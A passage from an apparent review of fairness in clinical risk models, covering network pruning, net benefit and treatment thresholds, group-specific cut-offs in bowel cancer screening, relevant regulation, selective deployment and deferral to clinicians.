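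| Faces by race and sex, 90% deleted | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% deleted | 3.0 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

The method kept every group within its tolerance on the training images, but on new images it did little better than fine-tuning alone. On CIFAR-100, the worst-hit class lost nearly 14 points more than the average. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that all the methods they considered, including their own, fail to reduce pruning's unequal effects on unseen data. They also quote results for FairGRAPE, which decides which parameters to delete based on how important each one is to each group. On new images in the first test, its worst-hit group lost 10.7 points more than average, compared with 2.1 for fine-tuning alone.

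The definition of fairness in these tests also gives patients little protection. Hashemizadeh and colleagues require pruning to reduce accuracy by about the same amount in every group, and Dai and colleagues use a similar criterion alongside the usual one. Pruning that lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% in one group and from 70% to 60% in another meets the criterion perfectly.

The skin studies avoid part of the problem by reporting results on images that the networks had not seen. But those images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results may not hold at another clinic. FairPrune has a further weakness because it computes saliencies on the training images. A large network may fit those images almost perfectly, and the saliencies may then be a poor guide to which parameters matter for new patients.

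Experiments on language models also suggest that the benefits of pruning are narrow. In *Breaking Down Bias* (2025), deleting neurons chosen for one context nearly eliminated the difference in the model's outputs in that context. Deleting neurons chosen to work across contexts achieved only part of that reduction, and the study found no set of neurons responsible for bias everywhere.

### From skin images to health records

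The closest this work comes to other clinical data is a study of chest X-rays. In *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022) consider a hospital that receives a network trained elsewhere and wants to correct it for its own patients. They estimate how strongly each unit influences the difference in average predicted risk between two groups, either among all patients or among true cases. The hospital gradually deletes the most influential units. Among the versions that perform above a chosen minimum, it keeps the one with the smallest difference.

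They report that pruning and related methods reduced bias while keeping performance stable, both in image networks and in fully connected networks of the kind that can process health records. But the performance minimum applies to all patients together, so it enforces only something like the average standard.

Many risk scores based on health records have no large network to prune. In a logistic regression, deleting a parameter means ignoring a clinical variable. Suppose such a model gives a patient a 27% risk of kidney failure (log-odds −1.0), and a high creatinine reading adds 1.2 to the log-odds. If the developer deletes that coefficient and changes nothing else, the log-odds fall to −2.2 and the predicted risk to 10%. A hospital that treats patients above 20% would no longer treat this patient. Refitting the model would let related variables make up some of the difference, but FairPrune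 does not refit.

The same problem can arise in a neural network for health records, because deleting parts of the network changes the predicted risks as well as the ranking of patients. The skin studies rely on F1 scores and gaps between groups, which don't measure calibration, so a developer who prunes a risk model would have to check calibration in each group and probably correct it.

The analysis by Tran and colleagues gives some indication of which patients ordinary pruning would put at risk. If a model's predictions are close to the Stanford death rates of 4.1% at ages 75 to 90 and 0.7% at ages 18 to 30, p × (1 − p) is about 0.039 for the older group and 0.007 for the younger one. This part of the curvature is more than five times as large for the older patients, so pruning a mortality model to save computing power could increase their loss more. That inference rests on an upper limit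 and ignores group size. Testing it would require measuring each age group's loss before and after pruning, using records the developer had set aside.

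## Treatment thresholds and net benefit for each group

A developer can measure every group's loss, AUC and calibration and still not know whether any patient is better off. A prediction affects a patient's health only if it changes what the doctor does and the treatment works. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10%. Raising a sick patient's predicted risk from 30% to 45% cuts the loss on that record by a third, but the hospital would have treated the patient anyway. Raising it from 9% to 11% cuts the loss by less than a tenth but gets the patient treated. AUC can also improve without changing anyone's treatment, for example when a model reorders patients who are all far above the threshold.

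### Counting treated cases and needless treatments

Net benefit counts the cases that a hospital treats and subtracts the needless treatments, discounted according to how harmful they are. For a group of N patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = (cases treated / N) − (non-cases treated / N) × t / (1 − t).

The discount, t / (1 − t), is the threshold expressed as odds. A doctor who treats patients at a risk of 10% or more regards treatment as only just worthwhile at 10%, where one patient in ten has the disease. The harm of nine needless treatments then equals the benefit of treating one case, so each needless treatment counts as a ninth of a case. At a threshold of 20%, each counts as a quarter of a case.

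The hypothetical hospital described earlier, with 1,000 patients in each of two groups, could close its gap in missed cases by lowering group B's threshold or raising group A's. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients at three values of t.

| | t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, before (60 cases, 60 false alarms) | 56.8 | 53.3 | 45.0 |
| Group B, lower threshold (80 cases, 240 false alarms) | 67.4 | 53.3 | 20.0 |
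| Group A, before (80 cases, 80 false alarms) | 75.8 | 71.1 | 60.0 |
| Group A, higher threshold (60 cases, 30 false alarms) | 58.4 | 56.7 | 52.5 |

Lowering B's threshold halves B's missed cases in every column, but it helps B only if the treatment is mild. If treatment is worthwhile from a risk of 5%, B gains the equivalent of about 11 treated cases. At 10% the extra cases and extra false alarms cancel out, and at 20% B, the group the constraint protects, loses the equivalent of 25. Raising A's threshold harms A at all three values. It would help A only if treatment were not worthwhile below a risk of about 29%, which would mean the hospital had been treating too many of A's patients from the start.

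The two baselines for a model are treating nobody and treating everybody. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and so does treating everybody when t equals the group's prevalence. When t is lower, treating everybody is better than treating nobody, so a model has to beat treating everybody to be useful.

A model can be about equally accurate for different patient groups without being equally useful for them. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) found this with a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be receiving opioids three to six months later. When they tested it on the records of 397,150 American veterans, the average AUC across patient groups was 0.69, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. But for patients who had received opioids in the year before surgery, the model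 was useful only at thresholds near 50%, compared with about 20% for patients in general.

Part of that difference comes from how common the outcome was among these patients. The net benefit of treating all of them reached zero at a threshold near 50%, which means about half went on to long-term use. A clinic willing to offer extra support at a risk of 20% could offer it to all of them and do nearly as well without the model.

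### How miscalibration moves the threshold

A hospital sets its treatment threshold on predicted risk, but patients benefit according to their true risk. If the two differ, the hospital is in effect using a threshold it did not choose. With the Kamiran–Calders weights in the simulation described earlier, a hospital that treats patients at a predicted risk of 10% or more would treat minority patients at a true risk of 12.6% or more and majority patients at 9.3% or more.

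Small shifts from the right threshold reduce net benefit only slightly, because the benefits and harms of treatment nearly balance for patients whose risk is close to it. Among 100 minority patients with a true risk of 12%, the hospital would leave 12 cases untreated and avoid 88 needless treatments, for a net loss equivalent to 2.2 treated cases. Large shifts, which equalized odds training can produce, reduce net benefit far more.

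The best-studied example concerns statins, which lower cholesterol. American guidelines recommend that doctors consider statins for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and high doses if it is above 20%. Doctors estimate this risk with a set of formulas called the pooled cohort equations. Researchers re-derived these equations from the records of 25,619 people in six long-running American studies, with and without a penalty for unequal error rates across Black women, Black men, other women and other men.

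| | Ordinary model | Equalized odds model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.827 | 0.822 |
| True risk at a predicted risk of 7.5% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| True risk at a predicted risk of 20% | 19.4% | 43.6% |
| Spread of false positive rates between groups at 7.5% (standard deviation) | 0.094 | 0.054 |

The penalty made false positive rates more alike and hardly changed AUC, as its designers intended. But a doctor who followed the guidelines with this model would consider statins for people at little more than half the intended risk, and would hold back high doses until the true risk was 43.6%, more than twice the intended 20%. The 43.6% estimate is uncertain because the test set had about 2,560 people and few were at high risk, but its 95% interval, roughly 33% to 54%, is still well above 20%.

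The researchers also tried recalibrating the ordinary model separately for each group. This brought the true risk at the lower threshold to 7.6%, almost exactly where it should be, but widened the spread of false negative rates from 0.020 to 0.038. At the upper threshold, it turned an overestimate of Black men's risk of about 3 percentage points into an underestimate of about 7. The recalibration set was small, so the correction for any one group at high risk was based on few people.

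### The case for calibration and a common threshold

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, argue that a developer should build the best-fitting model that is calibrated in every group, without constraining training, and then set the threshold according to the benefits and harms of the treatment.

They start from the expected value of treating a patient, which rises with the patient's true risk. Treatment is worthwhile when that risk is above the threshold where the expected value is zero. If patients with the same risk have the same benefits and harms from treatment regardless of group, this threshold is the same for every group. Applying it to a calibrated model's predicted risks then gives each group the largest net benefit the model's scores allow.

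Under such a policy, error rates normally differ between groups with different prevalence, as they did in the diabetes screening described earlier. To make the rates equal, a developer must move a group's threshold away from its best value, distort the group's scores (which has the same effect), or make the model fit worse. Each of these reduces net benefit for at least one group without increasing it for any other.

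The researchers tested this on American insurance claims from people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They trained models to predict a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years. They defined groups by race and ethnicity, by sex, by combinations of these, and by conditions such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease. They compared pooled training with separate models for each group, penalties on differences in loss or AUC between groups, and two versions of group DRO.

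They expressed net benefit as cardiovascular events avoided. They estimated that a statin cuts a person's risk by 27.5%, so it prevents about 2.1 events per 100 people whose risk is 7.5%. Setting the treatment threshold at 7.5% implies that the side effects and burden of treating 100 people are as bad as 2.1 events. Treating 100 people at a risk of 15% prevents 4.1 events, for a net gain of 2.1. Treating 100 people at 4.2%, the true risk at which treatment starts under the equalized odds model above, prevents 1.2 events, for a net loss of 0.9.

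Pooled training usually had the highest AUC in every group, and the penalties and group DRO typically did substantially worse. Separate models and the methods based on AUC improved calibration for some groups, which sometimes gave them a slightly higher net benefit. To test whether these gains went beyond calibration, Pfohl and colleagues adjusted every model's threshold to correct for its miscalibration. After this adjustment, no method did better than pooled training for any group at either the 7.5% or the 20% threshold.

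Next they added an equalized odds penalty and raised its weight from 0.01 to 10, and the AUC of every racial and ethnic group fell steadily. The unpenalised model had modestly overestimated everyone's risk, so calibration improved at the two lowest weights, 0.01 and 0.056. Net benefit hardly changed at those weights. At the highest weights the predictions bunched around the average risk, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, and net benefit fell markedly in every group.

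Most of that loss came from the misplaced threshold, and the hospital could recover it by adjusting the threshold. But the adjusted decisions no longer satisfied equalized odds, because the groups' error rates differed at least as much as they had without the penalty.

The pooled model was not well calibrated in this study, so a hospital that applied the guideline thresholds to its raw scores would have treated people whose true risk was too low. The case for pooled training therefore depends on checking and correcting calibration in each group. Stephen Pfohl also led the earlier hospital studies of penalties and group DRO, so the agreement among the three studies is not independent confirmation.

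### Where the argument stops

The proof that a common threshold is best applies to a given set of scores, but those scores may be poor. Suppose 8% of group B has a disease, and a model that can't distinguish between the group's members gives each of them a risk of 8%. The model is perfectly calibrated for B, but if the treatment threshold is 10%, the hospital treats nobody in the group and misses every case. The group's net benefit is zero, and comparing false negative rates would reveal the problem. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend looking for the model that fits each group best as well as checking calibration.

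The argument also assumes the records are equally accurate for all groups. The statin analysis took its outcomes only from claims data, so it could not detect whether one group's illness was undercounted.

Groups may also differ in how much they gain from treatment at the same risk. A drug that works less well in older patients, or harms them more, is worthwhile for them only at a higher risk. Under the theory of net benefit, the treatment threshold should then differ between groups, and treating all patients at the same risk alike would be a mistake.

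A hospital may lack the staff or equipment to treat everyone above the best threshold. Treating one patient then leaves less capacity for others, so the thresholds for different groups depend on each other.

### Comparing groups by how healthy they end up

Ordinary net benefit ranks models within one group, but it can mislead when a developer compares groups. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although a group with more disease suffers more from it. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put the missing disease burden back:

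subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + e × net benefit,

where p is the group's prevalence and e is the effectiveness of the treatment. A value of 1 means that the group is free of the disease, or that treatment has fully removed its effects. A value of 0 means that everyone in the group has the disease and nobody receives treatment. If a treatment prevents 58% of the cases it reaches, e is 0.58. Both e and the best threshold can differ between groups.

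The first application was to a model that selects people for a diet and exercise programme to prevent type 2 diabetes. The data came from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model selected people whose five-year risk of diabetes was 15% or more. The table shows the equivalent number of people free of diabetes per 10,000.

| | No programme | Model that uses ethnicity | Gain |
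|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

Net benefit rose in every group, and rose most in the group in the worst health. The gap between White and Asian people shrank by 48 units. A model without ethnicity as an input underestimated Asian people's risk, and their net benefit was 32 units lower (95% interval 16 to 49) than under the model that used ethnicity, a loss of more than half of their gain.

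Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also calculated the effect of enrolling a random 5% of people. Random enrolment narrowed the gap by 25 but made both White and Asian people worse off, because most of those enrolled did not need the programme. A gap in net benefit between groups can therefore shrink even when every group is worse off.

Their other example is lung cancer screening, with people grouped into five bands of neighbourhood deprivation. The model estimates the risk of lung cancer over six years, and people with a risk of at least 1.5% get a scan. The researchers assumed that screening cuts deaths from the disease by 20%. Compared with no screening, using the model raised the figure per 10,000 from 9,975 to 9,976 in the least deprived fifth and from 9,933 to 9,938 in the most deprived. The gains are tiny because lung cancer is rare and screening prevents only some of the deaths, but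 they were largest in the most deprived fifth (5.0) and the next most deprived (2.1).

At the 1.5% threshold, the model selects a little under 5% of people. If the health service can scan only 3%, it has to raise the threshold for at least some people. It could choose the thresholds that produce the largest total benefit, or keep the threshold low in the most deprived areas and raise it elsewhere. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues computed the Pareto frontier between the overall benefit and the benefit to the most deprived fifth. Along that frontier, the overall benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. With capacity to scan 1%, the ranges were 0.7 and 2.8.

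The choice therefore matters much more to the most deprived fifth than to the population average. The change meets the worst-off standard but fails the every-group standard, because people in other areas lose scans. The researchers point out that a health service could avoid the choice by paying for more scans.

These calculations depend on the assumed threshold and treatment effect. For instance, they assume that screening reduces deaths by 20% in every deprivation fifth, although people in deprived areas may have other illnesses that reduce the benefit of screening. The estimates for small ethnic groups are also imprecise, and the method does not correct for outcomes that doctors record less reliably in some groups.

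### A lower cut-off for women in bowel screening

Bowel cancer screening is a clear real example of a group-specific threshold. The faecal immunochemical test measures blood in a stool sample, and people above a cut-off are invited to a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Clark, Digby and colleagues (2021), in *Faecal haemoglobin concentrations in women and men diagnosed with colorectal cancer*, found that among Scottish patients with screen-detected cancer, women had less blood in their stool than men. A single cut-off can therefore miss a larger share of women's cancers than of men's.

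Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, use this case to argue for levelling up with tools that perform worse for some patients. The test involves no AI, but as with a risk model, a doctor acts when a number passes a threshold. Better data for the underserved group may take years to collect, while a hospital can lower the threshold at once.

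Since 2015, the Stockholm region of Sweden has screened people aged 60 to 69 for colorectal cancer with a cut-off of 40 micrograms of blood per gram of stool for women and 80 for men. Ribbing Wilén, Saraste and Blom (2022), in *Interval cancers in a population-based screening program for colorectal cancer*, followed 146,978 participants for two years and counted the cancers that screening found and those that appeared after a negative test. They also estimated the effect of using a cut-off of 80 for everyone.

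| | Women, cut-off 80 (estimated) | Women, cut-off 40 | Men, cut-off 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 1,230 | 2,212 | 1,845 |
| Colonoscopies | 1,100 | 1,944 | 1,577 |
| Cancers found by screening | 93 | 122 | 135 |
| Cancers after a negative test | 74 | 41 | 83 |
| Share of cancers found | 56% | 75% | 62% |

With the lower cut-off, screening found 29 more cancers in women, about 24% of all the cancers it found in them, and required 844 more colonoscopies. Abdulrahman and Trengove describe this gain as nearly 25% of the women who would otherwise have tested negative, but about 3% of the 982 women with levels between 40 and 80 had cancer. Nothing changed for men, so judged by missed cases, this is levelling up and meets the every-group standard.

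Lowering the cut-off led to about 29 more colonoscopies for each extra cancer found, so it raises net benefit if the health service considers a colonoscopy justified at a cancer risk of 3.4% or below. This calculation slightly understates the benefit, because some of the other 815 colonoscopies will have found growths that could later become cancer, and removing them also helps patients.

The same data also weaken the claim that the uniform cut-off was unfair to women. At a cut-off of 80 for everyone, 7.6% of women and 7.3% of men who tested positive had a cancer found, so a positive result meant nearly the same risk for both. The test found 56% of cancers in women and 62% in men, a difference within the range of chance. With the lower cut-off for women, 5.5% of women who tested positive had cancer. The programme therefore invites women to a colonoscopy at a lower risk of cancer than men.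 The argument for a common threshold would support this only if women gain more from each cancer found or suffer less from the procedure.

Men now have the larger share of missed cancers. After a negative result, cancers appeared in 12.6 of every 10,000 men and 6.0 of every 10,000 women. Ribbing Wilén and colleagues warn that the difference in cut-offs may have become too large and suggest that the programme consider lowering the men's. They also caution that men have more bowel cancer to begin with, and that the difference was no longer significant when they compared missed cancers with each sex's usual rate of the disease. Harlass, Knudsen and colleagues (2025) report in *Benefits of colorectal cancer screening using fecal immunochemical testing* that the Swedish rates of missed cancer were comparable between the sexes after two rounds of screening.

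Harlass and colleagues also estimated the benefit of separate cut-offs. They simulated yearly screening of Americans between 45 and 75 with two computer models, trying every combination of cut-offs from 10 to 50 in three age bands. With a year of healthy life valued at $100,000, the best cut-offs in both models varied by age, and men's were equal to or higher than women's. At the same cost as the current American cut-off of 20, only one model showed any improvement, of about one year of healthy life per 1,000 people, or less than half a day each. Their cut-offs were lower than most of those used in Sweden or Britain, where a change might matter more because more cancers go undetected.

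### Colonoscopies are limited

In Stockholm, the lower cut-off for women raised the total number of colonoscopies by nearly a third compared with a cut-off of 80 for everyone. A health service without that capacity could equalise results between the sexes by raising the men's cut-off instead, but Abdulrahman and Trengove reject this because it would miss more cancers in men. They want health services to analyse results by group before introducing a test, and to consider both those results and the available capacity when setting thresholds.

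Finding each additional cancer also takes more colonoscopies as the cut-off falls. For 100,000 people, 700 of them with bowel cancer, *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* estimates that a cut-off of 120 finds 389 of the cancers with 2,636 colonoscopies, and a cut-off of 8.5 finds 687 with 17,598, or about 50 more colonoscopies for each additional cancer. *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* identifies 30 as the cut-off with the best balance, which would reduce missed cancers by 28% in the population it studied and require about 48 more colonoscopies a week.

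England has chosen to lower the cut-off for both sexes from 120, which it used when Abdulrahman and Trengove wrote, to 80. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC* (2026) announced the change in January 2026, following the committee's 2018 advice to make the test more sensitive. NHS England (2026) expects the change to increase the number of screening colonoscopies it offers each year by 35%. According to Cancer Research UK, the aim is to reach all services by March 2028, and the committee regards 20 as the best cut-off. A lower common cut-off finds more cancers in both sexes while treating them the same, but it uses colonoscopies that a service might otherwise reserve for the group with more missed cases.

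### Objections to group-specific thresholds

Lowering a group's threshold causes more false alarms in the group that the hospital wants to help. In Stockholm, screening benefited 29 women by finding their cancers, but several hundred others went through an unpleasant examination and an anxious wait without benefiting. Calling this a benefit to women as a group adds up gains and losses that fall on different people.

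Abdulrahman and Trengove accept that lowering a group's threshold can cause harm. They recommend it only if an analysis by group has shown that the tool underdiagnoses that group, the follow-up carries little risk, the potential gain is large, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. As an example of low-risk follow-up, they cite a trial in which about 12,000 people had a colonoscopy and none suffered a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. Nurses in England also check that patients are fit for the procedure. Thresholds need regular review because patterns of disease change.

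These conditions exclude many uses of risk models. A false alarm that leads to a second reading of an X-ray does little harm, but one that leads to chemotherapy or a transfer to intensive care may do a great deal. Abdulrahman and Trengove discuss a commercial mammogram model that gives more false alarms for Black patients. They suggest that the higher rate could be acceptable if these patients were previously underdiagnosed, because a radiologist also reads every image. Without evidence of earlier underdiagnosis, the extra false alarms only make the service worse for these patients.

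The use of sex or race in the decision is contested. Abdulrahman and Trengove expect adjustments by race to meet more resistance than adjustments by sex because of the history of racist medicine. They regard race as a social category and defend its use only to raise the standard of care for groups that the health system has failed. Critics, whose views Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also report, object that including race in a formula encourages doctors to treat it as a biological fact. In the diabetes example, though, Asian people would have lost more than half of the benefit if ethnicity had been left out, so acting on this objection would harm the patients in worst health.

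A hospital can use group membership in two ways that people often confuse. It can include sex or ethnicity in the risk model and apply one risk threshold to everyone, so people with the same estimated risk get the same treatment. Or it can apply a different threshold to each group, so people with the same risk get different treatment. The diabetes model did only the first. The Swedish cut-offs probably do the second, since women with a positive test were less likely to have cancer than men with one.

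### The rules in force

In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services applied this to decision tools in a 2024 regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*. Fierce Healthcare reported that the regulation covers tools for uses including screening, risk prediction, diagnosis and resource allocation.

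Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), hospitals and other covered organisations have continuing duties to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each one. Neither duty prescribes a fairness statistic or requires a hospital to remove the trait. A hospital could try to meet these duties by documenting calibration and net benefit for each group, but the wording leaves open whether that would be enough. The duty to identify tools may not cover a model that excludes race but relies on closely related variables, even though its effects on patients could be similar.

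On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the regulation that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. A June 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the others remain in force.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin. A hospital that wants to use ethnicity in a risk model or to set thresholds needs one of the regulation's exceptions, such as the patient's explicit consent or the provision of health care. Sex and age are not on the restricted list.

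## Leaving a group out of a model's use

Changing the threshold does little for a group if the model barely distinguishes the group's sick patients from its healthy ones. A hospital can instead use selective deployment, withholding the model from that group and relying on ordinary care.

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend this choice on ethical grounds. They consider a developer whose model works well for most patients but badly, or unpredictably, for a group with few training records. The developer can:

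- delay the model until it works for every group;
- release it for everyone now;
- release it only for the groups it serves well.

### Breast cancer and melanoma

The first case is a University of Cambridge tool that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The researchers built it from the records of almost a million women and left men out. One man develops breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that women's records don't predict men's outcomes well.

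Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that leaving men out was right, since men who keep their existing care are no worse off. Releasing the tool for men could have led doctors to choose the wrong treatment for them, and adding the sparse male records might have made the predictions worse for women. Delaying the tool would have denied women a benefit without helping any man, which is levelling down.

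Melanoma is similar. The United States has about 30 light-skinned patients with melanoma for every dark-skinned one, and dark-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later. There are about 300,000 new breast cancers and 100,000 new melanomas a year, so the smaller group has roughly 3,000 patients in both cases. The difference is that dark-skinned patients have suffered historic injustice, including in medical research, which may be one reason for the lack of data.

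Vandersluis and Savulescu use the example of DermAssist, a Google smartphone app for skin conditions. The underlying model's training set had 46 images of the darkest skin type among 16,530, and the validation set had one among 4,146. Because there is no public evidence on how the app performs for dark-skinned patients, they ask hypothetically whether Google should offer it only to light-skinned patients if it helped them but harmed dark-skinned patients.

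They answer that a model should not be used for a group it predicts poorly for while more data is urgently gathered. A critic might compare this to an emergency room that turns patients away because of their race. They reply that a hospital can end that exclusion by changing its policy, but no policy can produce an accurate model without the necessary data. They admit that the contrast is imperfect, since the data may be missing only because nobody tried hard enough to reach those patients. Google could presumably afford to collect it, so the argument depends on there being obstacles that money cannot quickly remove.

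The answer also changes if the app does dark-skinned patients more good than harm. It might give them many false alarms but still get more of them to a specialist in time. Vandersluis and Savulescu would then release it to everyone, with accurate information about its error rates in each group. Excluding a group is therefore justified only if the model is worse than the care its patients would otherwise receive, not just less accurate than it is for the better-served group.

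They also say that developers should explain the exclusion to the people left out, say when they expect it to end, and urgently collect the missing data. Health services, they add, should make it easier and cheaper for these patients to see a clinician, and train clinicians to assess them. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, similarly calls for developers to state which groups are under-represented, why, and how they plan to limit the consequences.

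Excluding a group is harder to justify if exclusion causes the group additional harm, if good ordinary care isn't available, or if developers could collect the data soon. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn against extending their conclusions to common conditions such as diabetes, which disproportionately affects darker-skinned patients and for which there is ample opportunity to collect data. If a hospital can't reliably tell who belongs to the excluded group, they favour delaying the model for everyone.

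### The excluded group's result depends on ordinary care

A hospital that excludes a group from a model's use can meet a fairness constraint among the remaining patients regardless of what happens to the excluded group. The excluded group has no predictions to compare.

In this invented example, two clinics use the same skin cancer model. Each clinic has 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 20 patients in each group have cancer. For group B, the model and ordinary care lead to the same number of needless referrals, so the number of cancers found settles which is better. (Otherwise the clinic would compare net benefit.)

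| Cancers found, of 20 | Clinic with dermatologists | Clinic without dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the model | 18 | 18 |
| Group B, with the model | 12 | 12 |
| Group B, with ordinary care | 15 | 8 |
| Effect of leaving B out | 3 more found | 4 fewer found |

Leaving group B out helps it in the first clinic, where the gap between the groups shrinks from six cancers to three, but harms it in the second, where the gap grows to ten. An audit of the model's predictions would find no gap in either clinic, because it would cover only group A.

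It can be hard to tell which kind of clinic a health service has, as a British case shows. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and devices, assessed DERM, an AI tool that sorts skin lesions after a GP has made an urgent referral. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* allows services to use DERM while they gather more evidence, provided a healthcare professional also reviews the lesions of people with black or brown skin.

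According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, one of the main studies included no people with black skin, and in another they made up 1% of participants. The company's own data showed no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but the numbers were small. The company also argued that ordinary care serves these patients badly because clinicians diagnose their lesions less accurately and more often put them on routine waiting lists, where they may wait up to 12 months. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but if it is right, withholding the tool could leave these patients in the position of group B in the second clinic.

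The review requirement avoids much of this risk because both the tool and a clinician assess patients with black or brown skin. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, adding a review could raise the figure to about 98%. The review takes more clinician time and probably leads to more referrals of people without cancer. In one study, reviewers overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge.

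DERM also excludes some patients using criteria that don't refer to any group. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for it, including those on the palms and soles, where people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions. Patients with unsuitable lesions usually go straight to a dermatologist.

### Models that defer uncertain cases

Excluding a whole group is crude, because a model may work well for some of its members and badly for some patients outside it. Selective prediction is an alternative in which the model gives predictions for some patients and defers the rest to a clinician. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to choose whom to defer. A developer can estimate how uncertain each prediction is and defer patients whose predictions exceed a set limit, or use a separate algorithm to flag patients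 who differ from those in the training data. Both methods can fail for the patients who most need protection, so the paper recommends always involving a clinician when a prediction directly affects a patient.

Deferral works only if the model's errors are mostly among its uncertain predictions. Suppose a model is right about 60 of a group's 100 patients, and the hospital defers the 40 with the least certain predictions. If the model was right about 30 of those 40, it is right about only 30 of the remaining 60, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

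Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested deferral on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models deferred more cases, but the worst-served group gained less than the others or even lost accuracy. The X-ray models had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, and a network can learn to look for the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may be undiagnosed. When the researchers trained the models with group DRO, so that accuracy was similar across groups from the start, deferral improved accuracy for every group.

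*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports a similar failure for rare diagnoses in intensive care patients. A model trained to recognise 25 conditions from health records and chest X-rays had an average AUC of 0.739 when it made predictions for everyone, but 0.705 on average across different levels of deferral. It was overconfident, especially about under-represented conditions. Giving more weight to positive cases of rare conditions during training raised the average across deferral levels to 0.764. These groups are conditions, not demographic groups, but patients with an uncommon illness can be poorly served for the same reason.

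Deferrals may also fall mostly on patients who are already disadvantaged. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, cite evidence that predictions are more uncertain for under-represented groups. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a predicted risk of 50%. A risk of 30% has an entropy of 0.88 and a risk of 5% has an entropy of 0.29, so in many clinical uses the entropy limit will also defer more patients from groups with more disease, even if the model is equally well calibrated for everyone. Goetz and colleagues hold that deferred patients, whose decisions are made without the model, should see an expert clinician so that their care is of an equivalent standard.

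Clinicians may not treat deferred patients as they would have without any AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 American clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with a model. The model either showed all its predictions or withheld the potentially harmful ones, with a notice that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers decisions where the model's prediction was wrong, plus a few where it was correct but the researchers withheld it to make the system more realistic.

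| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. The effect was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such tools. The study did not compare patient groups, but if a hospital's model defers mostly on one group, most of the extra missed treatments would be in that group. The study's system withheld all of its wrong predictions, but a real system would show clinicians some of them.

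Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing uncertain predictions with a warning to withholding them. They argue that withholding them could be indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that it is a proportionate way to reduce errors. Their examples are predictions about consumer credit and reoffending, and they concede that warnings may not improve decisions. Excluding patients openly by skin colour raises a harder legal problem, because the Act allows almost no justification for direct discrimination. A hospital would probably have to argue that withholding an inaccurate tool from these patients does not treat them worse.

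Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, try to reduce the need for deferral. They train a specialised model for each group and a gating network that decides, for each image, how much to rely on each model and on a clinician. The system needs patients' group labels only during training. They report better trade-offs between accuracy, equity and clinician workload than methods that address only fairness or only deferral.

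### Objections

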